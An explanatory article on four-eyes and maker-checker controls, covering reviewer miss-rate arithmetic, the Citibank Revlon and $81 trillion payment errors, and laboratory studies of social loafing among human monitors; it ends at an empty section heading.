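# Four-eyes rules and layered review: when a second reviewer catches more errors and when reviewers rely on each other

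## What a four-eyes rule is and when two reviewers beat one

A four-eyes rule requires at least two people to approve an action or document before it takes effect. Banks apply it to payments, hospitals to certain drugs, nuclear operators to valves and weapons, and governments to official statements. Offices that issue AI-drafted text under their own name now also have to decide how many people should read it first. The second person is there to notice what the first overlooked, and sometimes does. But sometimes each assumes the other has done the reading, and the pair does worse than one careful person would have done alone.

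Several related terms overlap with the four-eyes rule. One is segregation of duties, which means dividing a process so that no single person holds every step. *SoD*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives the example that the person who authorises a paycheck should not also be able to prepare it. In trading firms, according to *Four eyes*, a reference page for treasurers on ACT Wiki, the front office makes deals and the back office settles the money, and neither does the other's job. The two offices don't necessarily examine each other's work.

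A maker-checker control is the banking form of the four-eyes rule. One person enters a transaction, another must release it, and the software prevents the same user from doing both. A two-person rule requires two authorised people to be present or to act together, mainly so that nobody can act alone. But people use these terms loosely. The standards for bank supervisors published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) put segregation of duties, cross-checking, dual control of assets and double signatures under the "four-eyes principle", so a bank can satisfy the principle with controls that do quite different things.

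### Stopping fraud and catching mistakes

Open Risk Manual's *Four Eyes Principle* lists two main risks the rule should reduce: mistakes and oversights in ordinary work, and fraud by insiders. The rule works differently against each.

A four-eyes rule makes fraud harder by preventing one person from completing a transaction alone. A clerk who wants to pay himself needs an accomplice, or a colleague who will sign anything. Much of the benefit comes from deterrence, because a would-be thief knows the second person might check. Collusion can defeat the control, so the federal security guidance reproduced in G5 Cybersecurity's *NIST SP 800-53* suggests rotating the people who hold the second approval.

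A second reviewer can't deter honest mistakes, because people don't know they are making them. The reviewer helps only by noticing them, so a signature from someone who hasn't read the page can deter theft but won't catch a wrong digit.

The launch procedure for American Minuteman missiles has separate safeguards against acting on an invalid order and against one person launching alone. Both crew members first compare the code in the launch order with a sealed copy from a safe. Each then turns a key, and the key slots are too far apart for one person to reach both. This distance stops a lone crew member even if the code was read carelessly, but it doesn't help if both crew members misread the code.

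In data-entry offices that used punched cards, one operator typed a record onto a card, a second operator typed the same record again on another machine, and that machine flagged any keystroke that differed. This caught typing errors but not forged invoices, which both operators would copy faithfully.

Formal definitions tend to require both kinds of protection. In NIST's *dual authorization*, each of the two people must be able to detect incorrect or unauthorised steps, but two signatures on a file don't show that either person checked for them. Watson and Sides (2018), in *Check Mate*, reviewed the checking arrangements of a British nuclear operator and found that its two-person checks had become a superficial routine. They also note that high-hazard industries trust such checks despite a lack of evidence that they work.

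### The arithmetic of two reviewers

A reviewer's miss rate, *m*, is the share of the errors present that the reviewer fails to catch. A reviewer who misses 20 errors in 100 has a miss rate of 0.20. If a second reviewer is equally good and their lapses are unrelated to the first reviewer's, they will miss a fifth of the remaining 20, which leaves 4. Two equally good, independent reviewers together miss *m*² of the errors.

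This product rule comes from engineering. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* uses a standard example from the political scientist Jonathan Bendor, a car with two separate brake circuits. If each circuit fails one time in ten, both fail together one time in a hundred. With a third circuit, all three fail together one time in a thousand.

Unlike brake circuits, reviewers know about each other, and Cymek, Jahn and Manzey point out in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* that this knowledge already breaks the assumption of independence. Suppose that sharing the task makes each reviewer less careful, so that each one's miss rate rises from *m* to *m′*, but their lapses remain unrelated. The pair then misses a fraction *m′*² of errors, which is worse than one person working alone only if *m′* is greater than the square root of *m*.

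| Miss rate of one reviewer alone (*m*) | Two independent reviewers, full effort (*m*²) | Break-even miss rate for each (√*m*) | Fall in each reviewer's detection that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.25% | 22.4% | from 95% to 77.6% |
| 10% | 1% | 31.6% | from 90% to 68.4% |
| 20% | 4% | 44.7% | from 80% to 55.3% |
| 50% | 25% | 70.7% | from 50% to 29.3% |

Reviewers' detection rates can fall a long way before adding a second person does net harm. With *m* at 0.20, each reviewer's rate has to fall from 80% to below about 55%. The best reviewers have the smallest margin in proportional terms. If each reviewer catches 95% of errors alone, their rates can fall by a little under a fifth before the pair is no better than one person, compared with about two fifths if each catches half.

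Larger teams have more chances to catch an error, but each member also has more people to rely on. Cymek and colleagues cite a calculation by Scott Sagan, who studies nuclear security, in which adding people makes each member about 15% less reliable. In that calculation, crews of two or three are still more reliable than a single operator, but reliability declines as the crew grows further and eventually drops below that of one person.

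All of this assumes that the reviewers' lapses are unrelated. Without that assumption, the quantity that matters is the conditional miss rate: the share of the errors missed by the first reviewer that the second also misses. The general formula is

total miss rate = first reviewer's miss rate × second reviewer's conditional miss rate.

When the reviewers are independent and equally good, the conditional rate is *m* and the formula gives *m*². When the second reviewer catches no errors that the first missed, the conditional rate is 1 and the second review adds nothing. Nuclear risk analysts use graded formulas for the cases in between.

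A fairly modest loss of care can make two reviews worse than one. Suppose a reviewer working alone would miss 20 of 100 errors. Knowing that a colleague will check afterwards, this reviewer reads faster and misses 30. The colleague trusts the first reading and catches only a fifth of those, or 6. That leaves 24 errors, a miss rate of 0.24. To match the 0.20 of a single careful review, the colleague would have to catch a third of the errors the first reviewer missed.

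The formula also implies that a second reviewer who catches nothing leaves the number of remaining errors unchanged, as long as the first reviewer is as careful as before. That number rises only if the first reviewer becomes less careful because a second check will follow, or if the second reviewer introduces mistakes or undoes a correct change. A test that counts only what the second reviewer caught will therefore miss the main risk. The test has to compare the result of both reviews with what one reviewer would have caught knowing that nobody else would check the work.

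### How the gain is lost

The gain can disappear through less effort, through anchoring, or through common-mode error.

The simplest is reduced effort, as when a bank employee only glances at a payment before releasing it because the colleague who entered it is known to be careful. Psychologists speak of social loafing when people put in less work because it is pooled with other people's, and of diffusion of responsibility when people feel less duty to act because others share it. Laboratory experiments on shared monitoring have measured the effect. It can affect both reviewers, so it can raise both numbers in the formula. *Checking, checks, second checks, double checks and independent checks*, by the safety consultancy Human Reliability, describes a plant that kept adding checks to an error-prone step until it had seven, though the writer admits the story may be exaggerated. All the checkers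 stood there together, each probably assuming that someone else was checking properly.

Anchoring is the influence of an earlier judgement on a later one. A nurse who hears "Can you check this is morphine 5mg?" is liable to read the label as morphine 5mg even if it says something else. A second reviewer who is working hard can still make this mistake, because they learned what to expect before looking. Watson and Sides mention a related failure, in which someone checking a superior's work has doubts but doesn't voice them, and this also counts as a miss in the arithmetic.

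A common-mode error is one that several reviewers miss for the same reason. For example, two engineers might approve a wrong valve setting because both learned the system from the same outdated drawing. Being more careful doesn't prevent such errors, and neither does keeping the reviewers apart. Suppose that 15 of the 20 errors one reviewer misses come from a false belief that the whole department holds. A second reviewer from the department will catch nearly all of the other 5, but neither the second reviewer nor a third from the same department will catch any of the 15.

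A milder version of this occurs almost everywhere, because errors differ in difficulty. Suppose half the errors in a document are easy, with a miss rate of 5%, and half are hard, with a miss rate of 35%. A single reviewer misses 20% overall. Two reviewers who don't communicate together miss 6.25%, compared with the 4% predicted by applying the product rule to the average. The errors that survive a first reading are disproportionately the hard ones, so *m*² is better treated as a best case for two similar reviewers than as a forecast.

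How far effort falls depends partly on what effort costs. Cheng (2005), in *Redundancy and Reliability*, set this out in a short economic model. Each of *n* checkers chooses a personal miss rate, β. A lower β costs more effort, *c*(β), and if an error gets past everybody, every checker suffers the same penalty *B*. With *p* as the chance that there is an error at all, checker *i* minimises

*p* × β₁ × β₂ × … × βₙ × *B* + *c*(βᵢ).

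The more colleagues a checker has, the less likely one person's lapse is to matter, so each checker chooses a higher miss rate as *n* grows. Cheng proves that the team's total miss rate still falls if the elasticity of the marginal cost of checking, with respect to the miss rate, is greater than 1, meaning that each further halving of the miss rate takes more effort than the one before. If every halving takes the same effort, the two effects cancel. A checker who would miss 20% alone lets that rise to 44.7% with a partner, the break-even point in the table, and the pair still misses 20%. Real checking probably does get harder as the obvious errors are found, which favours adding a second checker. But the model leaves out anchoring and shared beliefs, and its checkers care only about the penalty and the effort.

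The best-known warning against simply adding people is Sagan's article *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), which he wrote when officials were calling for more guards at American nuclear sites after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Sagan lists common-mode error, reduced effort and, instead of anchoring, overcompensation, meaning that people take bigger risks because they believe a backup will save them. In document review, this would be an author who stops checking the figures because someone else will. This does harm even if neither reviewer's miss rate changes, because more errors enter the draft.

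Yellman (2006), in *Redundancy in Designs*, argued that Sagan had overemphasised the pitfalls of redundancy. Bunn, in *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that Sagan's argument shows only that the size of a guard force needs careful thought, and leaves open whether more guards would bring a substantial benefit. For engineered systems, Paté-Cornell, Dillon and Guikema (2004), in *On the Limitations of Redundancies in the Improvement of System Reliability*, accept that duplicate parts rarely fail independently, but find that adding them still generally lowers the chance of failure. This fits the formula, because a pump does not run any worse with a spare next to it, so the first number stays the same and the spare can only help. With people the first number can change, so the engineering result does not settle whether a second reviewer helps.

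In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan simulated a growing guard force and found that common-mode error made security worse, while reduced effort mostly added inefficiency and aggravated the problem. This result does not carry over directly to review. Common-mode error in the model means infiltrators among both old and new guards, and adding guards can do harm because a larger force is harder to supervise and therefore easier to infiltrate. A reviewer who merely misses the same errors as a colleague wastes money but does no damage. An infiltrator is more like a reviewer who introduces a mistake while tidying up.

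### Sequential, parallel, blind and primed review

How much of the gain from a second review remains depends on two choices about how an organisation arranges the reviews. The first is whether they happen in sequence or in parallel. In sequential review, each person receives the work after the previous one has finished, as in a maker-checker control. In parallel review, several people examine the same version separately, and someone then combines their findings.

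The other choice is how much the second person knows about the first person's result. In an independent, or blind, check, the checker starts from the source material without seeing that result. In a primed check, the checker already knows it, as with the nurse and the morphine. The punched-card verifier worked sequentially and blind. A bank employee who checks a payment screen that a colleague has already filled in works sequentially and primed. Most office review is of this kind because it is quick.

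A blind check removes one source of anchoring, but it doesn't correct a false belief that both people already held, and they may still take less care if they know about each other. It can also come too late. The nuclear industry, in the definitions that Watson and Sides collect, distinguishes independent verification from peer checking. In independent verification, someone separated by time and distance from the original action confirms its result. In peer checking, two people stand together before the action and agree that it is the right one. The peer checker is far more open to the performer's expectations, but can stop the performer from operating the wrong valve. The independent verifier finds the valve in the wrong position afterwards, which helps only if there is still time to correct it.

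Parallel blind review requires a full second reading, and someone has to reconcile the results, but the overlap between the two reviewers' findings helps estimate how many errors remain. If each reviewer finds 80 errors and 64 of these are the same, each has caught 80% of what the other caught. This suggests about 100 errors in total, with 96 on the combined list and 4 still in the document. If the two tend to overlook the same things, the true number is higher. In sequential review, the errors the first reviewer caught are usually gone by the time the second begins, so there is no overlap to count. If the second reviewer then finds nothing, the document may be clean, or the reviewer may not have looked.

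## Three approvals for one wrong payment: Citibank and Revlon, 2020

In August 2020, two reviewers at Citibank checked a colleague's entry for a loan payment, found nothing wrong, and let almost $900 million leave the bank by mistake. Their emails from that evening and the next morning became evidence in court, so we can examine whether they failed to look for the error or looked and could not see it.

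### How a maker-checker control works

A payment starts with an instruction, such as a letter from a customer. The maker logs in and enters the payee, account, amount and date, and the software holds the entry in a queue. The checker logs in under a separate name, compares the entry with the instruction, and either releases the payment or returns the entry to the maker. A checker who finds an error usually has to return the entry rather than correct it, because otherwise nobody would check the correction.

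Banks also limit the size of payment each person can release. A clerk might be able to release payments of up to $50,000 and a manager up to $5 million, while larger payments need a third approval. The extra approver is usually more senior but may well know the software less well. The system also keeps an audit trail of who entered, changed and released each payment and when. This discourages fraud and helps investigators afterwards, but it doesn't help a checker spot a wrong entry.

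Some systems hide the amount or account number and have the checker retype it from the original instruction, so that the first entry influences the checker less. Retyping catches a wrong digit only in the retyped fields, and only if the instruction contains the right value.

Banking rules are firm about separating people but much vaguer about what the second person should check. The main international text is the *Framework for Internal Control Systems in Banking Organisations* (1998) from the Basel Committee, which sets common standards for bank supervisors. Under the framework, a bank should not let the same person approve a payment and make it. The bank should also have systems for approval and for verification and reconciliation, which means comparing the payments it intended with the money that actually moved. The framework is still in use, and the Committee's current standard on internal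 control and audit, *Principle 26* (2024), lists it as a reference. On operational risk, the Committee asks for controls that give "reasonable assurance", rather than a guarantee, that a bank's assets are safe.

The European Banking Authority (EBA) expects banks in the European Union to give conflicting steps in a transaction to different people. Its *Consultation Paper on draft amended Guidelines on internal governance* (2025) includes an optional template for recording each person's roles and duties. In Germany, the supervisor BaFin's minimum requirements for risk management (MaRisk) call for two votes on a loan that carries significant risk, one from the sales side and one from a department independent of it. None of these texts sets a number of approvals for a payment. Citibank required three for the Revlon payment, one more than an ordinary maker-checker control requires.

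### The payment of August 11, 2020

Revlon, the cosmetics company, borrowed $1.8 billion from a group of lenders in 2016. Citibank administered the loan, collecting Revlon's payments and passing them on to the lenders. *Citibank v. Brigade* (2022), the Second Circuit's appeal ruling, repeats almost word for word the trial judge's account of what happened.

Five of the lenders were exchanging their share of the loan for a share of a newer one. Revlon owed those five the interest that had built up, but no principal. To simplify the administration, it decided to pay interest to all the lenders, and sent Citibank the total of $7.8 million. The principal wasn't due for another three years. Revlon was in such poor shape that investors were trading the loan at 20 to 30 cents on the dollar.

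Citibank's team processed loans in a program called Flexcube. The easiest way to enter the exchange, and perhaps the only way, was to record it as if Revlon were paying off the whole loan. That triggered the interest payments to all the lenders. The maker then had to divert the principal to a "wash account", an internal account, so that it would stay in the bank. Afterwards the team would rebuild the loan without the five departing lenders.

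By default, Flexcube sent payments out by wire. To stop it from wiring out the principal, staff had to tick three boxes, labelled FRONT, FUND and PRINCIPAL, and enter the wash account's number beside each one. Citibank's manual gave this instruction with the word "ALL" in capitals. The maker ticked only PRINCIPAL. *Citibank's $900 Million Black Swan*, by the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, describes the resulting screen, which showed PRINCIPAL directed to an internal ledger account. The entry looked correct to anyone who didn't know about the other two boxes.

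Citibank called its procedure "six-eye" approval because a maker, a checker and an approver all had to agree. The maker and the checker worked for Wipro, an Indian outsourcing company, but handled only Citibank business. The approver was a senior Citibank manager in Delaware.

The maker built the transaction between 5:15 and 5:45 p.m. and emailed the checker that the principal was going to the wash account and the interest to the lenders. The checker reviewed the entry, agreed, and passed the same description to the approver. The approver replied, "Looks good, please proceed. Principal is going to wash." As the checker completed the release, Flexcube displayed a warning that funds would leave the bank and asked whether to continue. The warning didn't include an amount, and the checker expected the interest to leave, so he clicked yes. Citibank sent the lenders the interest plus $894 million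 of its own money.

At about nine the next morning, the checker began his routine search for "cash breaks", mismatches between the previous day's debits and credits. By 9:37 he had told the approver that the principal seemed to have gone out. Citibank started asking for the money back that afternoon. Managers acting for about 200 lenders returned some $385 million, but ten managers refused to return roughly $500 million.

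Citibank sued, but in February 2021 the trial judge, Jesse Furman, let the ten managers keep the money under a New York rule that protects a creditor who receives what a debtor owes and has no notice of any mistake. The Second Circuit set that judgment aside in September 2022 because the managers had notice of the mistake and the lenders were not yet entitled to repayment.

### Carelessness or a shared false belief

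Judge Furman found that the maker, the checker and the approver all believed that ticking PRINCIPAL was enough to keep the money in the bank. Their emails before the release support this finding. All three mentioned the wash account, so they knew that the main danger was the principal going out. The emails are only moderate evidence of careful checking, though, because the approver may have repeated the sentence the checker had just sent him.

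By the next morning, they knew that the entry had sent almost $900 million out of the bank by mistake, but they still could not see what was wrong with it. The checker wrote that the principal had been set to wash, and asked whether to report the problem to the technology staff. The approver suspected a "tech issue". He sent technical support screenshots to show that the right boxes were ticked, and warned his own team that Flexcube was not working properly. The maker sent screenshots too. More care the previous evening would probably not have helped, because they believed the entry was correct.

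The screenshots they sent to the technicians showed the boxes they had failed to tick. They had a motive to blame the software, but people trying to hide a mistake would hardly have sent those screenshots. During the day the approver learned that the team had set the fields wrongly, and by 1:53 p.m. he was describing the payment to colleagues as a processing error.

There are also signs of light checking. Both reviews and the release took place within little more than 15 minutes, between the maker's email and the checker's confirmation that the payment was done. Both reviewers received a description of what they should find before they looked, and neither appears to have opened the manual. The court record doesn't show how long either of them studied the screen, or whether the approver would have been more careful as the only reviewer. Laboratory experiments have measured reduced effort when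 people share checking, and this may well have played some part here.

Still, the false belief is enough to explain the payment, even if the reviewers tried as hard as usual. It also explains why nobody opened the manual, since people seldom look up a procedure they are sure they know. Reduced effort alone fits the evidence less well because it doesn't explain the confusion the next morning.

Anchoring probably made little difference either. If the checker had independently rebuilt the whole transaction from Revlon's instruction, he would still have ticked PRINCIPAL and left the other two boxes empty, given what he believed. The two versions would have matched, which would have seemed to confirm that the transaction was set up correctly.

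Flexcube's warning didn't help the checker tell a right entry from a wrong one either. The interest had to leave the bank anyway, so the same message would presumably have appeared if the maker had set all three fields correctly. If the warning had included the amount, the checker could have compared about $902 million with the $7.8 million he was expecting.

### Whether a fourth approver would have helped

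A fourth approver with the same training would have approved the payment too. For this error, the conditional miss rate was 1.

A bank can easily overlook this if it judges its controls by their overall results. Suppose, with invented figures, that makers enter 1,000 payments wrongly. Of these errors, 900 are slips, such as a mistyped digit, and each later reviewer catches 90% of the slips that reach them. The other 100 come from a false belief that the whole department shares, and no reviewer catches them.

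| Stage | Slips left | Shared-belief errors left | Total left | Total the product rule would predict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry by the maker | 900 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| After the checker | 90 | 100 | 190 | 190 |
| After the approver | 9 | 100 | 109 | 36 |
| After a fourth approver | 1 | 100 | 101 | 7 |

The bank would see that the checker misses 19% of errors. If it assumed that reviewers' lapses were unrelated, it would expect 36 errors to remain after the second review and 7 after the third, but 109 and 101 remain. The fourth approver helps catch slips but removes only 8 errors, and almost all the remaining errors come from the shared belief. The reviewers in this example try equally hard at every stage, so the break-even arithmetic for reduced effort doesn't apply.

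A fourth approver with different training might have done better. The payment came to court only because all three approvers were wrong, so their mistake doesn't show that everyone in the department would have made it. If half the department had known the rule about the other boxes and Citibank had picked approvers at random, one in eight chains of three would still have included nobody who knew it. A fourth person picked at random would then have had an even chance of knowing it. But Citibank didn't pick at random. The maker and the checker worked in the same team for the same outside company, and people who learn a program from each other tend to learn the same mistakes.

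A reviewer didn't need to know Flexcube well to catch the error. At about 5:30 p.m., before the money left, Citibank's team had sent each lender a statement of how much interest to expect, with no mention of principal. Anyone who compared the total on those statements with the total of the outgoing wires would have seen the difference, if Flexcube could show the wire total before release.

An outsider made a similar comparison the next morning. An administrator for funds run by HPS, one of the ten managers that later refused to repay, wrote to HPS, surprised that the full principal had arrived when Citibank's statement didn't show it. The administrator had the statement and the bank balance but presumably no access to Flexcube.

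The checker's own discovery also supports this. He approved the entry one evening and caught the error the next morning, though nobody had corrected his belief about the boxes in between. In the morning he was comparing records of money that had moved, and those records didn't depend on how he understood the settings. Basel's framework treats approval and reconciliation as separate controls, and here reconciliation caught an error that three approvals had missed, about 15 hours after the money had gone out.

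### The $81 trillion credit of April 2024

Less than four years later, Citibank's parent company, Citigroup, had a stranger failure. *Citigroup erroneously credited client account with $81 trillion instead of $280* (2025), a Financial Times report carried by The Irish Times, draws on an internal account of the event and two people familiar with it.

In mid-March 2024, a screen for possible sanctions violations blocked four transactions, worth $280 in total, to a customer's escrow account in Brazil. The bank soon cleared them, but they stayed stuck in the system. The technology team told a payments employee to enter them by hand in a rarely used backup screen, where the amount field was prefilled with 15 zeros that the user had to delete. The employee didn't delete them, and a second official assigned to check the transaction also missed the error. The bank processed the transaction at the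 start of the next business day. The published account doesn't explain how the amount became $81 trillion, since $280 followed by 15 zeros would be far more.

A third employee noticed a problem with the bank's account balances and found the error 90 minutes after the transaction was posted. Nothing in the reporting suggests that this person had studied the backup screen or knew about the zeros. The first two employees had dealt with the transaction as an entry waiting for approval, while the third saw its effect on the accounts. The credit was more than 30 times Citigroup's total assets, which were about $2.4 trillion at the time.

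The checker in the Revlon case also found the error in the accounts, after missing it himself on the screen. This suggests that in 2024, too, checking a different record mattered more than adding a third reviewer. A third reviewer looking at the same backup screen might have caught the mistake, but only by noticing what two colleagues had overlooked.

The two failures may have had different causes. The Revlon entry looked right to people who held a mistaken belief about it, while a figure in the trillions should look wrong to anyone who reads it and knows the payment is for $280. If the second official's screen displayed the full amount, inattention is a better explanation than a shared mistaken belief. But it's possible that neither employee knew the zeros needed deleting. The published account gives much less evidence than the court record for 2020, and doesn't include what the employees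 thought or what the second official saw.

Requiring the second official to retype the amount into an empty field would probably have exposed the error, because $280 would not have matched the first entry. It would not have helped in the Revlon case, where the amounts were right and only the destination was wrong.

No money left Citigroup this time. The bank moved the sum between two of its own ledger accounts and reversed the entry several hours after the employee found it. It told the newspaper that its "detective controls", which look for errors after processing, would also have stopped any funds from leaving. According to Entrepreneur's *Citigroup Mistakenly Credited a Customer with $81 Trillion Instead of $280*, the bank also said the amount was too large to have gone through. Both claims are plausible but come only from the bank. Any limit that would have blocked the outgoing payment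 didn't stop two employees from entering and approving it.

After both incidents, Citigroup emphasized automation. Its chief executive, Jane Fraser, called the Revlon payment a "massive unforced error" and pointed to manual processes that needed automating, as American Banker reported in *Citigroup wins appeal in $500 million Revlon transfer case*. In 2025 the bank again spoke of removing manual processes and automating controls. Automation would have removed the manual entry that led to both errors, but software had also helped cause them, through a default that sent principal out of the bank and a field filled with zeros. An automated control would have caught the Revlon error if it had compared the outgoing total with the interest due, but not if it had only checked that three people had approved the payment.

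The Irish Times also cites an internal report on near misses, in which a bank processes the wrong amount but recovers the money. Citigroup had 10 near misses of at least $1 billion in 2024 and 13 the year before. Several former regulators and bank risk managers considered near misses of that size unusual in the United States, but banks don't have to report them, so nobody can compare Citigroup properly with its rivals. The figures also don't show how often Citigroup's checkers miss errors, because they leave out the wrong payments that a checker stopped in time.

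## Laboratory tests of people who share a checking task

Psychologists can test in the laboratory whether people check more carefully when they work alone. They give the same checking task to some people alone and to others who believe a partner is doing it too, and count what each group checks and finds. Nobody can rerun the Revlon payment with a single approver to see whether that person would have studied the screen for longer.

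### Why people do less in groups

The research began with studies of emergencies. In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (Darley and Latané, 1968), students overheard what sounded like another participant having an epileptic seizure. Of the students who thought nobody else could hear it, 85% responded to the calls for help, compared with 31% of those who thought four others could too.

Latané, Williams and Harkins (1979), in *Many Hands Make Light the Work*, asked people to clap and shout, alone and in groups. Each person made less effort in a group, even after allowing for poor coordination. The researchers called this effect social loafing.

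Karau and Williams reviewed the research on loafing in 1993. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, summarise their explanation as follows. People work at a shared task only as far as they expect their own effort to help produce a result they value. According to the 2023 paper, people loaf more when nobody can judge their individual contribution, when the task seems unimportant, when a colleague is doing well, and when their work duplicates someone else's. A second check duplicates the first by design, so it always meets the last condition, but whether it meets the others depends on how the organisation runs it.

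A partner can also make people work harder. People may perform simple, familiar tasks better when others are present, or compete if everyone can see who did what. They may also try harder to make up for a weak colleague, which psychologists call social compensation.

### Two people watching the same machine

In 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published one of the first direct comparisons of pairs and individuals. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes in detail what appears to be the same experiment. In it, 144 students flew simulated flights, 48 of them alone and the rest in 48 pairs, with a computer aid that announced when a gauge or the map needed a response. The aid failed to announce six events that needed a response, and it gave a wrong instruction six times. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

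On average, the crews missed 1.85 of the six silent events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. A second crew member made no significant difference to either number. Explaining to students beforehand that people rely too much on such aids reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed to 2.59, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training and 3.31 after training that only told them to verify every instruction.

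This is weak evidence of loafing, because Skitka counted errors and didn't measure how often each person looked at the gauges. The co-pilot also had 75 multiplication problems to solve, and only the pilot could press the response buttons. Both crew members were also listening to the same aid. In another experiment in the same report, students with the aid missed on average 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 0.18 of them. Two people who both wait for an announcement will miss the same events even if neither is leaving the work to the other, which would make this a common-mode error.

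Researchers at the Technische Universität Berlin then measured the checking itself. In *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring* (Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel, 2013), 46 people ran a simulated chemical plant. Those who believed they shared the monitoring checked the automation less and were more likely to miss an unexpected failure. But people working alone did so well that pairs had little room to improve on them, so the experiment couldn't show whether two people do better than one.

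Cymek and colleagues tried to settle the question in 2016 with 36 participants, nearly all of them students, who ran a similar plant for about 48 minutes. They ordered chemicals by mental arithmetic, opened and closed valves to change the coolant, and watched an automated system that diagnosed problems in reaction chambers. To check a diagnosis fully, a participant had to click on two readings, such as temperature and pressure. All 144 diagnoses were correct, although the participants had been led to expect occasional mistakes.

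One group did all the work alone. In the other group, each person had a partner at the next workstation, behind a partition, who supposedly shared the monitoring. The experimenters told people in this group that only the team's result counted, and that a fault found by either partner would count for both.

People working alone fully checked 112 of the 144 diagnoses on average, while people with a partner each checked 85. This difference was statistically significant (*p* = 0.03), meaning that chance alone would seldom produce one so large. Together, partners covered 125 diagnoses, because each checked some that the other skipped, but this was not significantly more than people working alone checked (*p* = 0.18).

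In the experiment by Cymek and colleagues, people working alone left 32 diagnoses unchecked and pairs left 19, which is 40% fewer. The researchers concluded that loafing can cancel the whole gain from a second person. But with only about nine pairs, a real improvement of that size could easily fail to reach statistical significance, so the results are also compatible with a useful gain.

More worryingly, the pairs' clear lead in the first two of the 12 four-minute blocks almost vanished after that, except in the ninth block. People working alone checked slightly more as they got used to the task, while people with partners checked slightly less. The test lasted only 48 minutes, whereas colleagues in a bank or hospital check each other's work for months.

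### Less effort or the same items twice

Partners might also fail to gain because they check the same items and skip the same ones. In the chemical plant, for example, both might be busy with the coolant at the same time. We can test this explanation with the 2016 averages by calculating how much a pair would cover if the partners chose independently.

| | Diagnoses fully checked | Left unchecked |
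|---|---|---|
| One person working alone | 112 | 32 |
| One person with a partner | 85 | 59 |
| Pair, if the partners' choices were unrelated | 119 | 25 |
| Pair, as measured | 125 | 19 |
| Pair, if each had worked as hard as people alone | 137 | 7 |

The pairs covered slightly more diagnoses than they would have if the partners' choices were unrelated, so the shortfall from 137 comes from reduced effort, not overlap. People working alone left 22% of the diagnoses unchecked, so a pair would do no better than one person if each partner left 47% unchecked. The partners left 41% unchecked, just below that break-even point.

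*Redundant Automation Monitoring* (Cymek, 2018) reports two more experiments on shared monitoring, this time with automation that failed. People who shared the task and expected only the team to be evaluated found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and even a pair's combined result was no better than one person's. People who shared the task but expected feedback on their own performance afterwards checked and found about as much as people working alone, and their combined results were better than one person's.

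A pair can still catch more failures than one person working alone, even if each partner finds 25% fewer. If partners' misses are unrelated, the drop cancels the gain only when people working alone catch about 89% of failures. If they caught 60%, each partner would catch 45% and the pair about 70%. So the lack of a pair advantage in 2018 means that people working alone were very good at the task, that partners missed the same failures, or that the experiments were too small to show a gain.

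The feedback result suggests that effort was the main cause. Expecting feedback would make people try harder, but it wouldn't make partners' misses less alike if both found the same failures hard to spot. In the 2013 experiment by Manzey and colleagues, a group that expected individual feedback also loafed less. Individual feedback is therefore the best-supported remedy in this research, although the evidence comes from a single laboratory.

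### One checker after another

Most office review is sequential. A 1997 experiment by Conte and Jacobs came closest to this kind of review, because its participants looked for errors in a document. According to the summary in Cymek (2024), *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, the second reader spent less time on the document and missed more errors when a highly reliable person had already reviewed it. This didn't happen when the first reader was less reliable.

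Cymek also describes two experiments in which people searched ultrasound images of a copper part for cracks and pores. In one, inspectors who expected someone to check after them found about as many flaws as inspectors working alone. In the other, second inspectors checked the work of a colleague who had found only 66% of the flaws. Those told beforehand that the colleague was highly experienced did no worse than those told nothing about the colleague. They seem to have judged the colleague by the work they were checking.

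In 2022, Cymek and Manzey used the simulated chemical plant again, with two people checking product quality one after the other. When the second person couldn't see the first one's verdicts, neither loafed. When the second person could see the verdicts, which were almost always right, that person checked less and less as the session went on and missed more of the remaining defects than people working alone. The second person didn't spend the time saved on the other task, which was theirs alone. The first person didn't slacken, perhaps because someone else would see the verdicts. In both experiments, pairs still found more defects than individuals.

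In 2024 Cymek tested whether the same would happen when people had nothing else to do. Participants searched 320 grainy images, made to resemble mammograms, for the letter E. The images contained 36 Es, and 92 Fs as distractors. Participants had to move the mouse over the blurred images to reveal them, so the computer could record how much of each image they uncovered and how long they took. A coloured frame warned participants when they were slow.

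In the first experiment, with 60 people, the second inspector could not see the first inspector's marks. People working alone found 40% of the Es, first inspectors 50% and second inspectors 46%, and these differences were not significant. Pairs found 71%, far more than people working alone and close to the roughly 73% expected if partners' misses had been unrelated. Second inspectors missed 54% of all the Es and about 58% of those their partner had missed. Their misses were therefore nearly independent of their partners', much more so than those of the Revlon approvers.

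Pairs detected more, but they spent a combined 15.3 seconds on each image, compared with 8.0 seconds for one person. They also raised 3.0 false alarms over the whole session, compared with 1.6. Cymek didn't test one person with twice the time, so some of the extra detection may come from longer searching rather than from having a second person.

In the second experiment, with 57 people, second inspectors saw marks that supposedly came from their partner but that Cymek had scripted. The marks were all correct for the first three quarters of the session, and there were none in the last quarter, as if the partner had become tired or distracted.

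| | Seconds per image | Es found in the last quarter, out of 9 | False alarms in the whole session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 7.6 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| First inspector | 8.9 | 4.0 | 3.8 |
| Second inspector | 7.0 | 3.1 | 0.4 |
| Pair combined | 16.0 | 6.1 | 4.3 |

Second inspectors searched for significantly less time than first inspectors, but this isn't clear evidence of loafing, because they didn't differ significantly from people working alone in time or in Es found. First inspectors differed more from people working alone, spending 17% longer on each image (*p* = 0.07). They expected someone to see their marks, which may have made them more careful. If this effect holds up in larger samples, showing the first reviewer's work to the second would lower the first reviewer's miss rate, even if the second reviewer then relied on it. First inspectors also raised more false alarms than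 people working alone, but the difference wasn't significant.

The pairs' score of 6.1 needs some caution because Cymek calculated it by combining the results of real first inspectors with those of second inspectors who had been looking at the script. The real first inspectors found fewer than half of the Es, but no second inspector saw how incomplete their marks were. Seeing those mistakes might have made the second inspectors search harder.

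### A robot as the first checker

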